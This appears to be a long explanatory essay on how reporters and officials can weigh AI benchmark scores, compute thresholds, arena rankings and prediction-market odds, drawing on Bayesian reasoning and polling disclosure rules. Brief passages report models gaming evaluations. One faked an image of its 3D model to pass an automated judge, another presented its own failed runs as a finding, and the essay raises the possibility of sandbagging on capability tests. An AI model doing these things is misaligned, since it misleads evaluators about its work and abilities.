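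In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. The Commission acknowledges that few companies use that much today. California counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the main run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has crossed California's threshold, even if it mentions only the main run in its launch post.

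**Compute used after deployment.** A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or many copies work together. Both take extra compute with each use, but the EU counts only compute used before deployment. A developer can therefore sell a more capable service without changing the model's official figure. This seems to matter more each year. In Epoch AI's latest data, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

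### Is compute harder to fake than a test score?

Compute is in some ways harder to game than a benchmark score. A developer can raise a benchmark score almost for free by training on the answers, but using more compute is expensive. A run of 20,000 chips for 90 days comes to 43 million chip-hours, or about $86 million at $2 an hour. Before training begins, a developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use, so a regulator can act before there is a model to test.

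Outsiders can check a disclosed compute figure in two independent ways. They can calculate the number of operations from the model's design and the number of training tokens, and they can calculate the most operations the chips could have done from the hardware. A false figure may imply that the chips did more than they could have. Anyone can inspect part of the design of a downloadable model. Epoch AI, for example, used DeepSeek-V3's published settings to confirm that most of its 671 billion parameters were where DeepSeek's description put them. A reporter with a FLOP figure from a developer can ask for the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the number of tokens and the parameters active per token, and make both calculations.

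These checks work only if the developer discloses its inputs. The cost of compute discourages companies from using more of it, but doesn't stop them from reporting less than they used. In the EU, a false report now risks a large fine, but a misleading figure in a launch post usually risks only bad press. The Commission also accepts honest estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold. Developers also have some choice in what to count, so a company near the threshold may be able to report a figure below it without lying.

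Compute is a weaker guide to ability than it used to be, and the European Commission calls it an imperfect proxy. R1 matched o1, yet V3's training plus Epoch AI's high estimate for R1's reinforcement learning comes to 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times as much compute as GPT-4 without clearly beating rivals' best models. A high, well-documented figure is good evidence that a developer spent a lot on training, but a low figure is much weaker evidence that a model is harmless, especially if the developer won't disclose whether it was trained on a larger model's outputs.

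## Deciding how much weight the number deserves

A reporter or official who has traced a number, asked who gains from it and run the checks for its kind still has to decide how far it should change their mind. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, breaks that decision into three estimates: how likely the claim was before the number appeared (p), how likely the number would be if the claim were true (a), and how likely it would be if the claim were false (b). The new belief is

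p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

The maker of Model X, from the invented press release, announced first place on the arena. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% belief that Model X really is the most capable model, because three or four developers could plausibly be ahead. If it does lead, there is an 80% chance of a first-place announcement, since even the best model can miss the top spot through bad luck or a style that voters dislike. If it doesn't lead, there is a 10% chance that luck or style puts it first anyway. The announcement then raises the reader's belief to

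0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 77%.

Suppose the maker tried many private variants on the arena and published the best one, so that the chance of a first place without a true lead is 40%. The same calculation then gives a 0.24 / 0.52, or 46%, chance of a true lead. An announcement with the same wording is much weaker evidence in this case.

If each entry from a weaker developer has a 10% chance of coming first, submitting five independent entries raises the developer's chance to 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Real variants resemble each other, so it would need more than five to reach 40%. Extra entries also help a developer that truly leads, but it already had an 80% chance. Even if its announcement became certain, the reader's belief that the developer leads would reach only 52%.

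The number multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the ratio a/b, which is 8 without the private variants and 2 with them. Two readers who start from different beliefs can therefore agree on how strongly the announcement supports the claim.

| Belief before | After, if a false first place has a 10% chance | After, if it has a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 18% |
| 30% | 77% | 46% |
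| 50% | 89% | 67% |

These percentages are guesses, and nobody should print them. Guessing them is useful because it makes a reader estimate b, a step people tend to skip. The number of variants, the margin of error and the choice of tests can help a reader judge how often the company could have made this announcement if the claim weren't true.

The rule works for low numbers too. Say an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and a test finds no sign of it. A model without the ability gets that result 90% of the time. If a model with the ability gets it only 10% of the time, the official's estimate falls to about 5%. But if the testers made little effort, or the developer may have trained the model to do badly, a model with the ability might get that result 40% of the time, and the estimate would then fall only to 16%.

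The lack of an announcement can also be evidence. If Model X's maker was known to be testing on the arena and announced nothing, the reader's belief that the model leads should drop from 30% to about 9%.

How sure a reader needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An editor about to print "the most capable model in the world" should want much more than 77%. A ministry choosing five models for a trial loses little by including one at 46%.

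### Trust attracts gaming

Bayes' rule treats the chance of a false announcement as fixed, but that chance depends partly on how much people care about the number. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) work out what a reader should do about this, using the examples of search engines, whose rankings website owners try to influence, and colleges, whose applicants study to the test. The argument also applies to AI scores.

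In a simple version, each developer has a true ability and a gaming ability. Both are measured from the average developer, both have a variance of 1, and they are independent of each other. The reader puts a weight w on the published signal, and developers game in proportion to that weight:

signal = truth + w × gaming ability.

The reader's estimate of the truth is w × signal. Subtracting the truth leaves an error of

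w² × gaming ability − (1 − w) × truth,

and the average squared error, or loss, is

(1 − w)² + w⁴.

The first term is the loss from using too little of the signal, and the second is the loss from the gaming that the reader's trust caused.

| Weight | Loss | How a reader gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Ignores the signal |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | Trusts it by half |
| 0.59 | 0.29 | Commits to the best weight in advance |
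| 0.68 | 0.32 | Keeps refitting until the weight stops changing |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | Trusts it a little less than fully |
| 1 | 1.00 | Trusts it fully |

Giving the signal full weight is as bad as ignoring it. A naive reader starts with full weight, because data from before anyone gamed the signal would support a weight of 1. After developers respond to that weight, half of the variation in the signal is gaming, and new data support a weight of only 0.5. Developers then game less, so the next estimate is 0.8 and the one after that is 0.61. The sequence settles at 0.68, where the data produced in response to the weight support that same weight.

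Frankel and Kartik's main result is that the reader can do better by committing to a weight below 0.68. At 0.68 the reader is already using the data as well as possible, so lowering the weight slightly loses almost no accuracy, while the drop in gaming immediately improves the data. The best weight is 0.59. The reader must keep to it even though the cleaner data would justify a weight of 0.74, because raising the weight would bring the gaming back.

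If higher stakes made developers game twice as much for the same trust, the self-consistent weight would fall to 0.5 and the best committed weight to 0.42. Whenever true ability and gaming ability are unrelated, the committed weight is at least about 79% of the self-consistent one. Most of the discount therefore comes from recognizing that a number is gameable, and the rest from committing to a weight in advance.

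The result depends on several assumptions, some of which fit AI better than others. One is that developers differ in how well they game the number, because a reader could subtract any inflation that was the same for everyone. This seems to hold on the arena, where Meta tested far more private variants than smaller companies did. The model also assumes that the reader uses a straight-line rule, and Frankel and Kartik describe it as deliberately stylised, so 0.59 is not a figure to apply to an actual leaderboard.

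The result also assumes that gaming is worthless to the reader. A company that wants a chatbot for the general public might value a developer's skill at pleasing arena voters. With the numbers used here, if that skill makes up more than about 38% of what the reader cares about, the result reverses and the best weight is above the self-consistent one.

Finally, the reader has to be important enough for developers to respond to the reader's choice of weight. A regulator, a large buyer or a widely used index may be that important, but a single reporter isn't. A reporter can't change how much developers game the number, so the right weight depends on how much everyone else trusts it. If everyone else trusts it fully, the reporter's best weight is 0.5.

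When several numbers are available, Frankel and Kartik's reasoning suggests reducing the weight most for those that are easiest to game. Their example is credit scores, which should depend more on the length of a borrower's credit history if that is harder to manipulate than the share of available credit they are using. Artificial Analysis moved in this direction when it gave private tests more weight in its index.

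### One measurement, several sources

The calculations so far have dealt with one number at a time. The Model X press release has an arena rank and a market price, and a reporter who writes it up adds a news story that quotes both. Together, the three are close to one piece of evidence, because the market pays out on the arena rank and the story repeats the two numbers.

Signals that share errors add little to one another, just as forecasters with the same blind spots do. If the errors of any two have a correlation r, n equally good signals are worth only as much as

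n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With no correlation this is n, and with perfect correlation it is 1. Add the company's launch post, and Model X has four signals. At a correlation of 0.7, they are worth 4 / 3.1, or about 1.3 independent ones.

Ignoring the overlap can make a reader much too confident. A reader who doubled the odds for each of the four signals would go from 30% to 87%, but counting them as 1.3 signals gives about 51%. The first signal alone gives 46%, so the other three add only about 5 points. A single additional test by someone with different questions and different graders, if it also doubled the odds, would take the reader from 46% to 63%.

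Nobody can look up r for a particular set of articles. A practical substitute is to suppose the original measurement was wrong and count how many of the articles would contain the same mistake.

Press coverage of the Remote Labor Index shows how this happens. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs developed the index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects such as floor plans and animated advertisements. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's version is at least as good. In July 2026, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave Claude Fable 5's score as 16.1%, as did the newsletter Import AI (2026) and the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *AI打工大排行* (2026).

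All three articles repeated the same unfinished measurement, so their agreement did not confirm it. 新智元 explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects, and that the score would be 14.6% if Fable 5 failed all the missing ones. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%. That matches 38 successes in 240 projects, while the earlier 16.1% matches 35 in 218, so the testers probably finished the remaining projects and Fable 5 passed three of them.

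Launch coverage often relies on the developer's own numbers. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that one of the two new Claude models led on 13 of 15 score lines, but those lines come from Anthropic's comparison table. The story adds that several rows have no score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and that Fable 5.2 ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon on one coding test. Those details help a reader judge the table, but the 13 wins are still a single piece of evidence from the developer.

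Evidence that looks separate can also overlap. Two days later, O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reported that Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points. Artificial Analysis ran those tests itself, so the result adds to the evidence in Anthropic's table. But the index and the table both include AA-Briefcase, the test of long office projects, so a flaw in that test would affect both.

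### What it costs to dismiss every number

A reader who has seen enough stories about gaming may decide to ignore all numbers about AI. In Frankel and Kartik's model, that is as bad as believing everything. A reader who gave the gamed announcement about Model X no weight would stay at 30% when the evidence supports 46%. The mistake gets worse as evidence accumulates. To justify ignoring all of it, a sceptic has to explain how separate testers, with different tasks and graders, could all be fooled in the same direction.

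There is good reason to doubt any single test. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had just reviewed eight more benchmarks. It graded one as verified and three as flawed, and found too little information to judge the other four. Eight is a small sample, but it suggests that an unfamiliar benchmark shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt.

Three separate evaluations nevertheless put the same two models on top. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first on Artificial Analysis's index. They also took the top two places on Epoch AI's index, which weighs tests by a different method, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored 166 on that index's current scale and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Epoch AI then tried six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, and the same two led, each meeting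 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

The tests agree much less about which model is first. Lee found that Astra led on mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 points to 167. Mantell and Stewart report that by late October Fable 5.1 had 166 points on the overall index, so its score had changed by as much as its original gap to Astra. It was then tied with Gemini 4 Argon and behind Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra, which shared first place.

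The same pattern appeared with November's new models. Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first. The research firm SemiAnalysis ran its own test, GDPx, which has 206 tasks in fields from chip design to law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though it rated the model poorly at software engineering. The two rankings came out two weeks apart, which may explain part of the difference. A reader can put a lot of weight on which models are in the leading group and very little on their order within it.

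#### The Remote Labor Index

The clearest evidence of rapid progress comes from a test that is hard to game. When the Remote Labor Index appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of its projects to a professional standard. The best score rose to 4.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 and then to 15.8% with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026.

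Chance can't explain the rise from 2.5% to 41.3%, because on 240 projects the margin of error is about 2 points either way for the lower score and about 6 for the higher one. Leaked answers are also less useful here than on a multiple-choice test, because an agent has to produce a drawing, a video or a working 3D model that a human evaluator will accept. Half of the projects took the professionals more than 11.5 hours, according to 新智元.

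Part of the increase comes from better test conditions. For its July results, the Center for AI Safety used stronger agent software, added a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it improved, and allowed up to 24 hours per project. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 a project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it costs more to run. A customer could buy much the same set-up, so this isn't gaming, but the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% doesn't come from better models alone. Even if better conditions accounted for half of the latest score, the other half would be about eight times the starting figure.

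The Center also turned down a chance to publish higher numbers. It had built an automated judge to replace its expensive human evaluators and tuned it on older models, where it matched the human result of about 3%. But the judge gave newer models much higher scores than humans did, with 17.9% against 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% against 8.3% for Opus 4.8. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model, which a judge could catch only by opening the 3D model. The Center warns about fast AI progress, and the automated judge would have given it a more dramatic chart, so its decision to keep the human evaluators is a reason to trust the index more.

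The judge put the models in nearly the right order, so a reader could have given its ranking a fair amount of weight and its percentages hardly any, which is often the right way to treat a flawed number.

#### Proofs that a computer can check

Some results leave almost no room for gaming. Anthropic announced that its new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language so exact that a computer program can check each step. The program accepts or rejects the proof regardless of the writer's style or reputation. Mathematicians still need to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means and that the proof assumes nothing extra, but both checks are far shorter than the proof.

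A model that can't prove a theorem has almost no chance of producing a valid proof of it, so a checked proof settles whether the model can do it. It doesn't show how often the model fails at similar work or how much help people gave it, so a reporter still has to ask the developer about those.

#### Numbers that hold claims back

Ignoring every number would also discard the best evidence against exaggeration. Hong and colleagues stress that 65% was not close to a pass, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of its runs returned no answer, and it then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch AI's own index,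 met its standard for employees.

Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the same exercise because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. Such tests show which parts of a job AI has taken over and which it still gets wrong, and they are a better guide than impressions from the most recent demonstration.

### Ranking the evidence

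The examples suggest sorting evidence by how hard it would be to fake and whether it would still hold up if the other evidence turned out to be wrong. Economists have studied the first question. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Skreta and Perez-Richet look for the best test design when the person taking the test can falsify the input at a cost.

Keeping a test private usually makes it harder to game, but its scores can still mislead if it measures the wrong skills. In their simulation of the AI market, Dave and colleagues compared public benchmarks with ones whose questions and scoring weights were hidden. Hiding these details narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most benchmarks and widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden questions rewarded. They present this result as a hypothesis to test on real data.

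The table ranks kinds of evidence roughly from strongest to weakest. An item can rank higher if it goes against its publisher's interest, or lower if the checks for its kind find a problem. The ranking also depends on the claim, so the last column lists the claims each kind can support.

| Evidence | Cost to fake | Independence | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof that anyone can download | Close to impossible | Anyone can rerun the check | The model can do this at least once |
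| Several tests by different organisations that agree | High, because a developer would have to game each one | High, unless the tests share tasks | Which models lead, and how fast they are improving |
| Real projects that human evaluators compare with a professional's work | High | Depends on one organisation's evaluators | How much work of that kind AI can complete |
| Compute figure with chips, hours and tokens | High to overstate, low to understate | Separate from test scores | How much computation the training took |
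| One outside test on public questions | Low if the answers are also public | The tester is separate, but the questions may have leaked | Performance on those tasks |
| Arena rank at launch | Low for a developer that can try many variants | Real voters, but the developer chose the entry | What the site's visitors like |
| Price in a busy market that pays on a ranking | Often tens of thousands of dollars | Low, since it depends on the ranking | What traders expect the ranking to show |
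| Developer's own score | Low | None from the developer | What the model did in the developer's set-up |
| Price in a market with little money in it | Sometimes under $100 | Low | What a few traders think |
| Story or briefing that repeats any of these | Nothing to fake | None | Where to look for the original |

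## Wording the number for readers: what carries over from polls and markets

Careful judgement about a number helps readers only if the wording conveys it. Opinion pollsters have had this problem for decades. A poll, like an arena score, turns a sample of answers into a figure that interested parties quote, and pollsters and news agencies have written rules about what must be reported alongside it.

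### What pollsters publish with a result

Members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for survey researchers, amended their rules in June. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires them to release certain details with any public result, including who sponsored the research, who carried it out, the exact questions, the dates, the number of interviews and the weighting. They must also name the original source of the money if it wasn't the sponsor. Readers should be able to find all this without following several links.

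The British Polling Council's *A Quick Guide for Journalists* (2023) has a shorter list for news stories: who commissioned the poll, when and how the pollster conducted it, whom it interviewed and how many, and the percentage holding each view. Most of these items have a counterpart in AI.

| Rule for a poll | Rule for an AI number |
|---|---|
| Name the sponsor and the pollster | Name who ran the test and who paid, and say so if either is the model's developer |
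| Give the exact question | Give the benchmark's version and the harness, or the resolution rule of a forecast |
| Say whom the pollster interviewed | Say which tasks the test contains or who voted |
| Give the dates | Give the date of the test and the exact model |
| Give the number of interviews | Give the number of tasks, votes or forecasters |
| Explain the weighting | Say whether style control was on, or how an index weights its tests |
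| Release findings that cast doubt on the published ones | Say how many variants the developer tried and how the others did |

The last rule would change AI reporting most. Under the British Polling Council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure*, a client may keep a private poll secret, but once it publishes part of the poll, the polling company must also release any other findings that cast doubt on that part. The duty falls on the polling company because the client has a reason to withhold those findings. Applied to Arena, the rule would let a developer test variants privately, but once the developer announced a rank, Arena would have to publish any results that made the rank look less impressive.

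AAPOR's members also promise that if a client distorts their findings, they will correct the distortion in a forum as similar as possible to the one where it appeared. Arena came close to this when it publicly criticised Meta's handling of the experimental Llama 4 Maverick.

Disclosure doesn't show that a poll or benchmark is good. The British Polling Council does not judge its members' methods, and AAPOR bars its members from citing their membership as proof of competence. Similarly, a complete benchmark record, such as one on Evaluation Cards, can describe a bad test.

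#### Decimals, subgroups and ties

The council's advice on reading polls applies almost unchanged to AI scores. It warns journalists about small movements between polls, small gaps within a poll, outliers, small subgroups and fine detail. If 51% support something and 49% oppose it, a reporter can safely say only that the public is more or less evenly divided. Percentages should be whole numbers, such as 54% rather than 53.7%. Benchmark tables often report scores to a decimal place even when the test has a few hundred tasks and the margin of error is several points.

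Leaving out people who answer "don't know" can change a poll's headline figure. If 30% of the sample have no view and 60% of the rest agree with a statement, only 42% of the whole sample agree. Leaving out ties has the same effect on an arena score. If 30% of a model's contests are ties and it wins 60% of the rest, it has won 42% of all its contests, or 57% if a tie counts as half a win. The 60%, 42% and 57% figures are all accurate, so a reporter should say which one a developer is quoting.

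### The Associated Press on sponsors and single polls

Many American newsrooms follow the stylebook of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency. *AP stylebook creates new guidance* (Tobitt, 2018) reported that AP added a chapter on polls in April 2018, after poll-based predictions of several votes had been wrong. The American Press Institute's *How to report on polls and surveys* reproduces the chapter's main rules. Under these rules, a poll isn't news merely because it exists, and a reporter must not open a story with pre-election results, put them in the headline or write about nothing else.

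The equivalent rule for AI would be that a leaderboard rank is never a story by itself. A change at the top of the arena belongs in an article about what the new model can do, what it costs or who will use it. The rule shouldn't cover results such as a computer-checked proof of a famous theorem, which is news on its own because no second test is needed to confirm it.

AP also requires that a poll come from a source without a stake in the result. Applied literally to AI, this would rule out nearly every benchmark score in a launch announcement. That is too strict, because the developer is often the only one with results on launch day, and readers reasonably want to know them. An older version of the entry, reproduced in Associated Press' *AP Stylebook on polls and surveys*, suits AI better. It tells reporters to be wary of polls paid for by candidates or interest groups, and to highlight the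 sponsor of any they use. For a first-party score, the developer should be the subject of the sentence: "Anthropic reports that its new model completed 41% of the projects", not "The new model completed 41% of the projects".

AP's rule is not to report a poll if the pollster or sponsor refuses to provide the information needed to judge it. The same rule would work well for AI test scores when the developer won't name the test's version or settings. Reporters would lose little by leaving out such a score, since it can't be compared with other scores.

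*Polls surveys what AP says* (2007), a copy of AP's entry on polls, tells reporters to get the margin of error for the poll and for each subgroup the story mentions, and to give it in "percentage points", not "percent". Likewise, a reporter who quotes an arena's ranking for mathematics or French needs the margin for that category, which is wider than the margin for the whole site.

AP recommends a short description of the method in any story that relies heavily on a poll, and offers an example of about 30 words that gives the sample's size, dates and source. A similar description of an arena score might read, "Arena calculated the score from 4,273 votes cast up to mid-November by visitors to its website, who chose between two anonymous answers."

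### What investment firms have to show

Investors have long had to deal with people who advertise only their best results. If a fund manager had 20 accounts that returned 5% on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best one would be expected to have returned about 12%. An advertisement featuring that account would be accurate but useless for judging the manager's overall performance.

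The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) are meant to prevent this. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, maintains them. They are voluntary, but a firm can't claim to comply for only part of its business. It must group its accounts by strategy into "composites" and include every fee-paying account it manages at its own discretion in at least one. Closed accounts stay in the historical record, so a firm can't improve its past results by dropping failures. A firm normally starts by reporting at least five years of results and builds up to ten.

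An AI developer following the same principle would define a group before testing, such as all the variants it is considering for one release. It would then publish the whole group's results, including those of withdrawn variants, beside the best score.

The comparison is imperfect because an investor who hires the manager will probably get something like the average account, while an AI developer's customer gets the particular variant that was released. The average of the discarded variants is a poor guide to that product, but the number of variants still helps readers judge how much luck contributed to the winner's score. Reporters can't impose a reporting standard on developers, but they can write "the best of 12 versions that the company tested" when they know the figure.

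Financial markets also have disclosure rules. In the United States, a brokerage analyst who publishes research on a company must disclose in the report any financial interest in it. Someone who writes about AI benchmarks could likewise disclose shares in a developer, a paid advisory role or an open bet on which model will lead. Newsrooms have begun to write rules about such bets.

### What caveats do to readers

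Editors sometimes cut a margin of error because they fear it will make readers distrust the story. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested whether it does in four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only the number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number was 4.52 without a caveat, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat. Only the verbal caveat lowered trust by a statistically significant amount.

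The range was less than 5% either way, so the number was fairly precise. The vague sentence left readers to guess how wrong the number might be, and they apparently guessed too high. Across all four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a sentence lowered it by 0.55. A range hardly changed trust in the people behind the number, while a sentence lowered it by 0.21. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but didn't affect trust in its source.

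In the BBC experiment, some readers of a live article about the labour market saw that unemployment had risen "to an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", and others saw 3.9% alone. Readers who saw the range thought the figure less certain but trusted it just as much. Adding only the word "estimated" made no detectable difference, and neither "estimated" nor "around" had worked in earlier laboratory tests. Putting "an estimated" before a FLOP count therefore probably doesn't tell readers that the count could be three times too high.

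In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, and this made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers noticed that there was a range but, without context, could not tell whether it was wide. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, is very wide, but few readers will know that a good measurement would have a much narrower one. The range needs a plain sentence after it, such as "METR can't tell whether the true figure is closer to one working day or to eight."

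These experiments dealt with statistical error in official figures, which nobody was suspected of manipulating. Van der Bles and colleagues leave doubts about the quality of the underlying evidence to future research. The most important caveats for AI numbers, such as a developer having chosen its best variant, are of that untested kind. It would be reasonable for these caveats to lower trust by more, since readers should trust a doubtful number less.

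#### When readers see a probability

Probabilities cause a different misunderstanding. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Westwood, Messing and Lelkes showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an invented Senate race. Some saw the leading candidate's expected vote share, some the chance of winning, and some both. The forecasts described the same race, in which an expected 55% of the vote corresponded to an 87% chance of winning.

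People who saw the 55% vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote on average. People who saw the 87% chance of winning expected 64.6%, a landslide. About 8.6% of those who saw only the chance of winning gave a vote share within a point of it, probably because they mistook one for the other. When people saw both figures, that fell to 2.1%. The vote share also misled people, since those who saw it put the chance of winning at about 60%, far below 87%.

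AI market prices have the same problem. When traders gave Google a 97% chance of leading Arena's ranking at the end of November, its best model had 1,539 points. If the best rival had 1,520, Google's model would have won about 53 of every 100 votes between them. A reader who saw only the 97% could easily think Google's model beats its rivals nearly every time.

Half of the people who saw a vote share also saw a margin of error of two points, and this changed none of their judgements. The BBC experiment, which seems to conflict with this result, asked about something different. Readers recognise a range as a sign of uncertainty, but they don't use it to work out whether the leader is really ahead, which takes some statistics. A reporter therefore has to work this out for them, write "too close to separate" when that is the case, and include the margin for anyone who wants to check.

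Westwood and colleagues also found that probabilities can change behaviour. In their election game, 1,171 people could pay $1 to vote, and each gained or lost $2 depending on whether their team won. Players voted less often as the forecast probability moved away from even odds. Turnout was about 3.4 percentage points lower for a team with a 70% chance of winning than for a team with an even chance. Changes in the forecast vote share had no detectable effect. Similarly, an official who reads that one company has a 97% chance of having the best AI might stop looking at the others.

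### How often the margin reaches print

Polling is a discouraging precedent because its rules are clear and reporters often ignore them. In *Reporting the polls*, Louwerse and van Dijk (2021) collected 13 earlier studies from ten countries and found that on average only about a quarter of news reports on polls gave the margin of error. The figure was 84% in a study of front-page stories in Danish broadsheets and zero in a study from Singapore. In Spain, where the law requires the margin, 46% of reports included it.

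Reporters can state a poll's margin of error and still misinterpret it. In a 2003 study of American network news, half of the reports that gave a margin interpreted it wrongly, for instance by naming a leader whose lead was smaller than the margin.

News outlets' choice of which polls to cover adds to the problem. *Transforming Stability into Change* (Larsen and Fazekas, 2019) matched all 487 polls of voting intentions that eight firms conducted in Denmark between 2011 and 2015, including unpublished ones, with 4,147 news articles. Support for the parties was mostly stable, but outlets were more likely to cover polls that differed from the previous one, and they wrote up even small differences as change. Politicians' reactions then made the changes seem more important, and information about uncertainty did not correct that impression. Reporters may be tempted to do the same with an AI leaderboard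 where first place changes hands by four points every few weeks.

The quality of poll coverage depends partly on what the pollster supplies. Louwerse and van Dijk found that Dutch reporters between 2010 and 2017 were more likely to include the margin of error when the pollster's own report did. The effect was strongest when the headline figure was a range. If a pollster publishes "15–19 seats", a reporter has no single number to copy. Arena's "rank spread" column already gives a range, but it sits beside an ordinary rank that is easier to quote. A leaderboard that listed a model only as "1st–3rd" would probably prevent more bad headlines than advice to journalists would.

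More methodological detail doesn't always help readers. Louwerse and van Dijk cite an experiment in which readers remembered a poll better when the article gave four methodological details than when it gave one, and worse when it gave eight. For an arena rank, four good details to include are who runs the ranking, who votes, whether the lead exceeds the margin of error, and how many versions the developer tried. Other details can go in a linked note.

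### Whether odds belong in the news

In 2026 several newsrooms wrote staff rules about prediction markets. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, now forbids employees to use these markets to bet on news events, even events they don't help cover. They may still bet on sport and join small office pools, where legal, if they don't cover those events. NPR, the American public broadcaster, has a similar ban that also covers things NPR controls, such as who will appear in its Tiny Desk concerts. The New York Times' standards editor told staff in a memo that betting on news events violates the paper's principles.

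Such a ban is useful in AI coverage because a reporter who knows that tomorrow's story will expose a rigged arena entry could bet tonight against the company that made it. The newsroom codes don't bind the people who run leaderboards, whose decisions can settle a market directly. Journalists have good reason to ask Arena whether its employees may trade on its rankings.

In *Rules of the Road for Newsrooms Grappling With Prediction Markets*, Dick Tofel, who has drafted newsroom ethics codes, proposes minimum rules that would bar top editors and business executives from these markets entirely and bar reporters from betting on subjects they cover or might soon cover. These limits follow the rules on share ownership in his codes. If a newsroom's owner has a deal with a market, Tofel wants the newsroom always to tell readers how it benefits. He also worries that a newsroom tied to one market may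 promote that market's phony stories or cover its insider trading too leniently.

Dustin Gouker, who writes a newsletter about prediction markets, argues in CJR's *Are Prediction Markets Actually Good for Journalism?* (2026) that newsrooms should print the odds. He says markets quantify things that are otherwise hard to estimate, react faster than polls, and combine polling with other information. He also thinks news organisations are bad at forecasting and markets are better. But he would not use a price as the only input to a story, and he mentions two recent misses in busy markets. Traders expected Ken Paxton to win the Texas Senate primary easily, but John Cornyn finished ahead. They also expected the US to gain 60,000 jobs in February, but it lost 90,000.

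In CJR's *A Bet Is Not a Poll* (2026), G. Elliott Morris, who used to lead the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, calls it "incredibly irresponsible" to accept market prices uncritically as true probabilities, and argues that nobody has to report them. The article adds that reporters can examine a pollster's methods, funding and record, but have no real way to find out why a market's price is what it is. Nathaniel Rakich, a former FiveThirtyEight editor, points out that people who bet on elections aren't a representative sample and that readers tend to round a 70% chance up to certainty.

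Others object to how journalists describe market prices. Vincent, in *The Media Needs to Dig Deeper Into the Value Claims*, criticises CNN for calling prices on the prediction market Kalshi a "chance", because richer traders have more influence on the price. Reiss (2026), in *We Need to Kick Prediction Market Betting Out of Journalism*, would forbid reporters to cite prices as valid forecasts. Reiss's example is a Wall Street Journal story on the odds of American troops entering Iran, which contained little besides the odds and linked to Polymarket, a partner of the Journal's publisher.

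Gouker is right that prices can contain information not available elsewhere, and two misses don't refute him, since even a good forecaster's favourites sometimes lose. But his argument is weakest for the AI contract that reporters quote most, the "best AI model" market. That market pays out according to a public table, so its price mainly adds traders' guesses about upcoming releases. Reporters can use the price in a story about those releases, but the table is a better source for a story about which model is best.

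Writers who quote a market price should describe the contract, as in "Traders on Polymarket were paying 97 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if Google tops Arena's ranking at the end of November." This is longer than "Google has a 97% chance of having the best AI", but readers learn from it what the bet is about and that people are betting. If the amount of money in standing offers is small, writers should state that amount next.

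AP's rules for polls would exclude all prediction-market prices, since every trader has a stake in the result. Those stakes make markets informative, so it would be a mistake to judge markets by the same rules. But according to ProPublica, AP has a deal with Kalshi, a prediction market, and readers who know AP's standard for polls may not realise that it doesn't cover the odds.

### Where the comparison with polls breaks down

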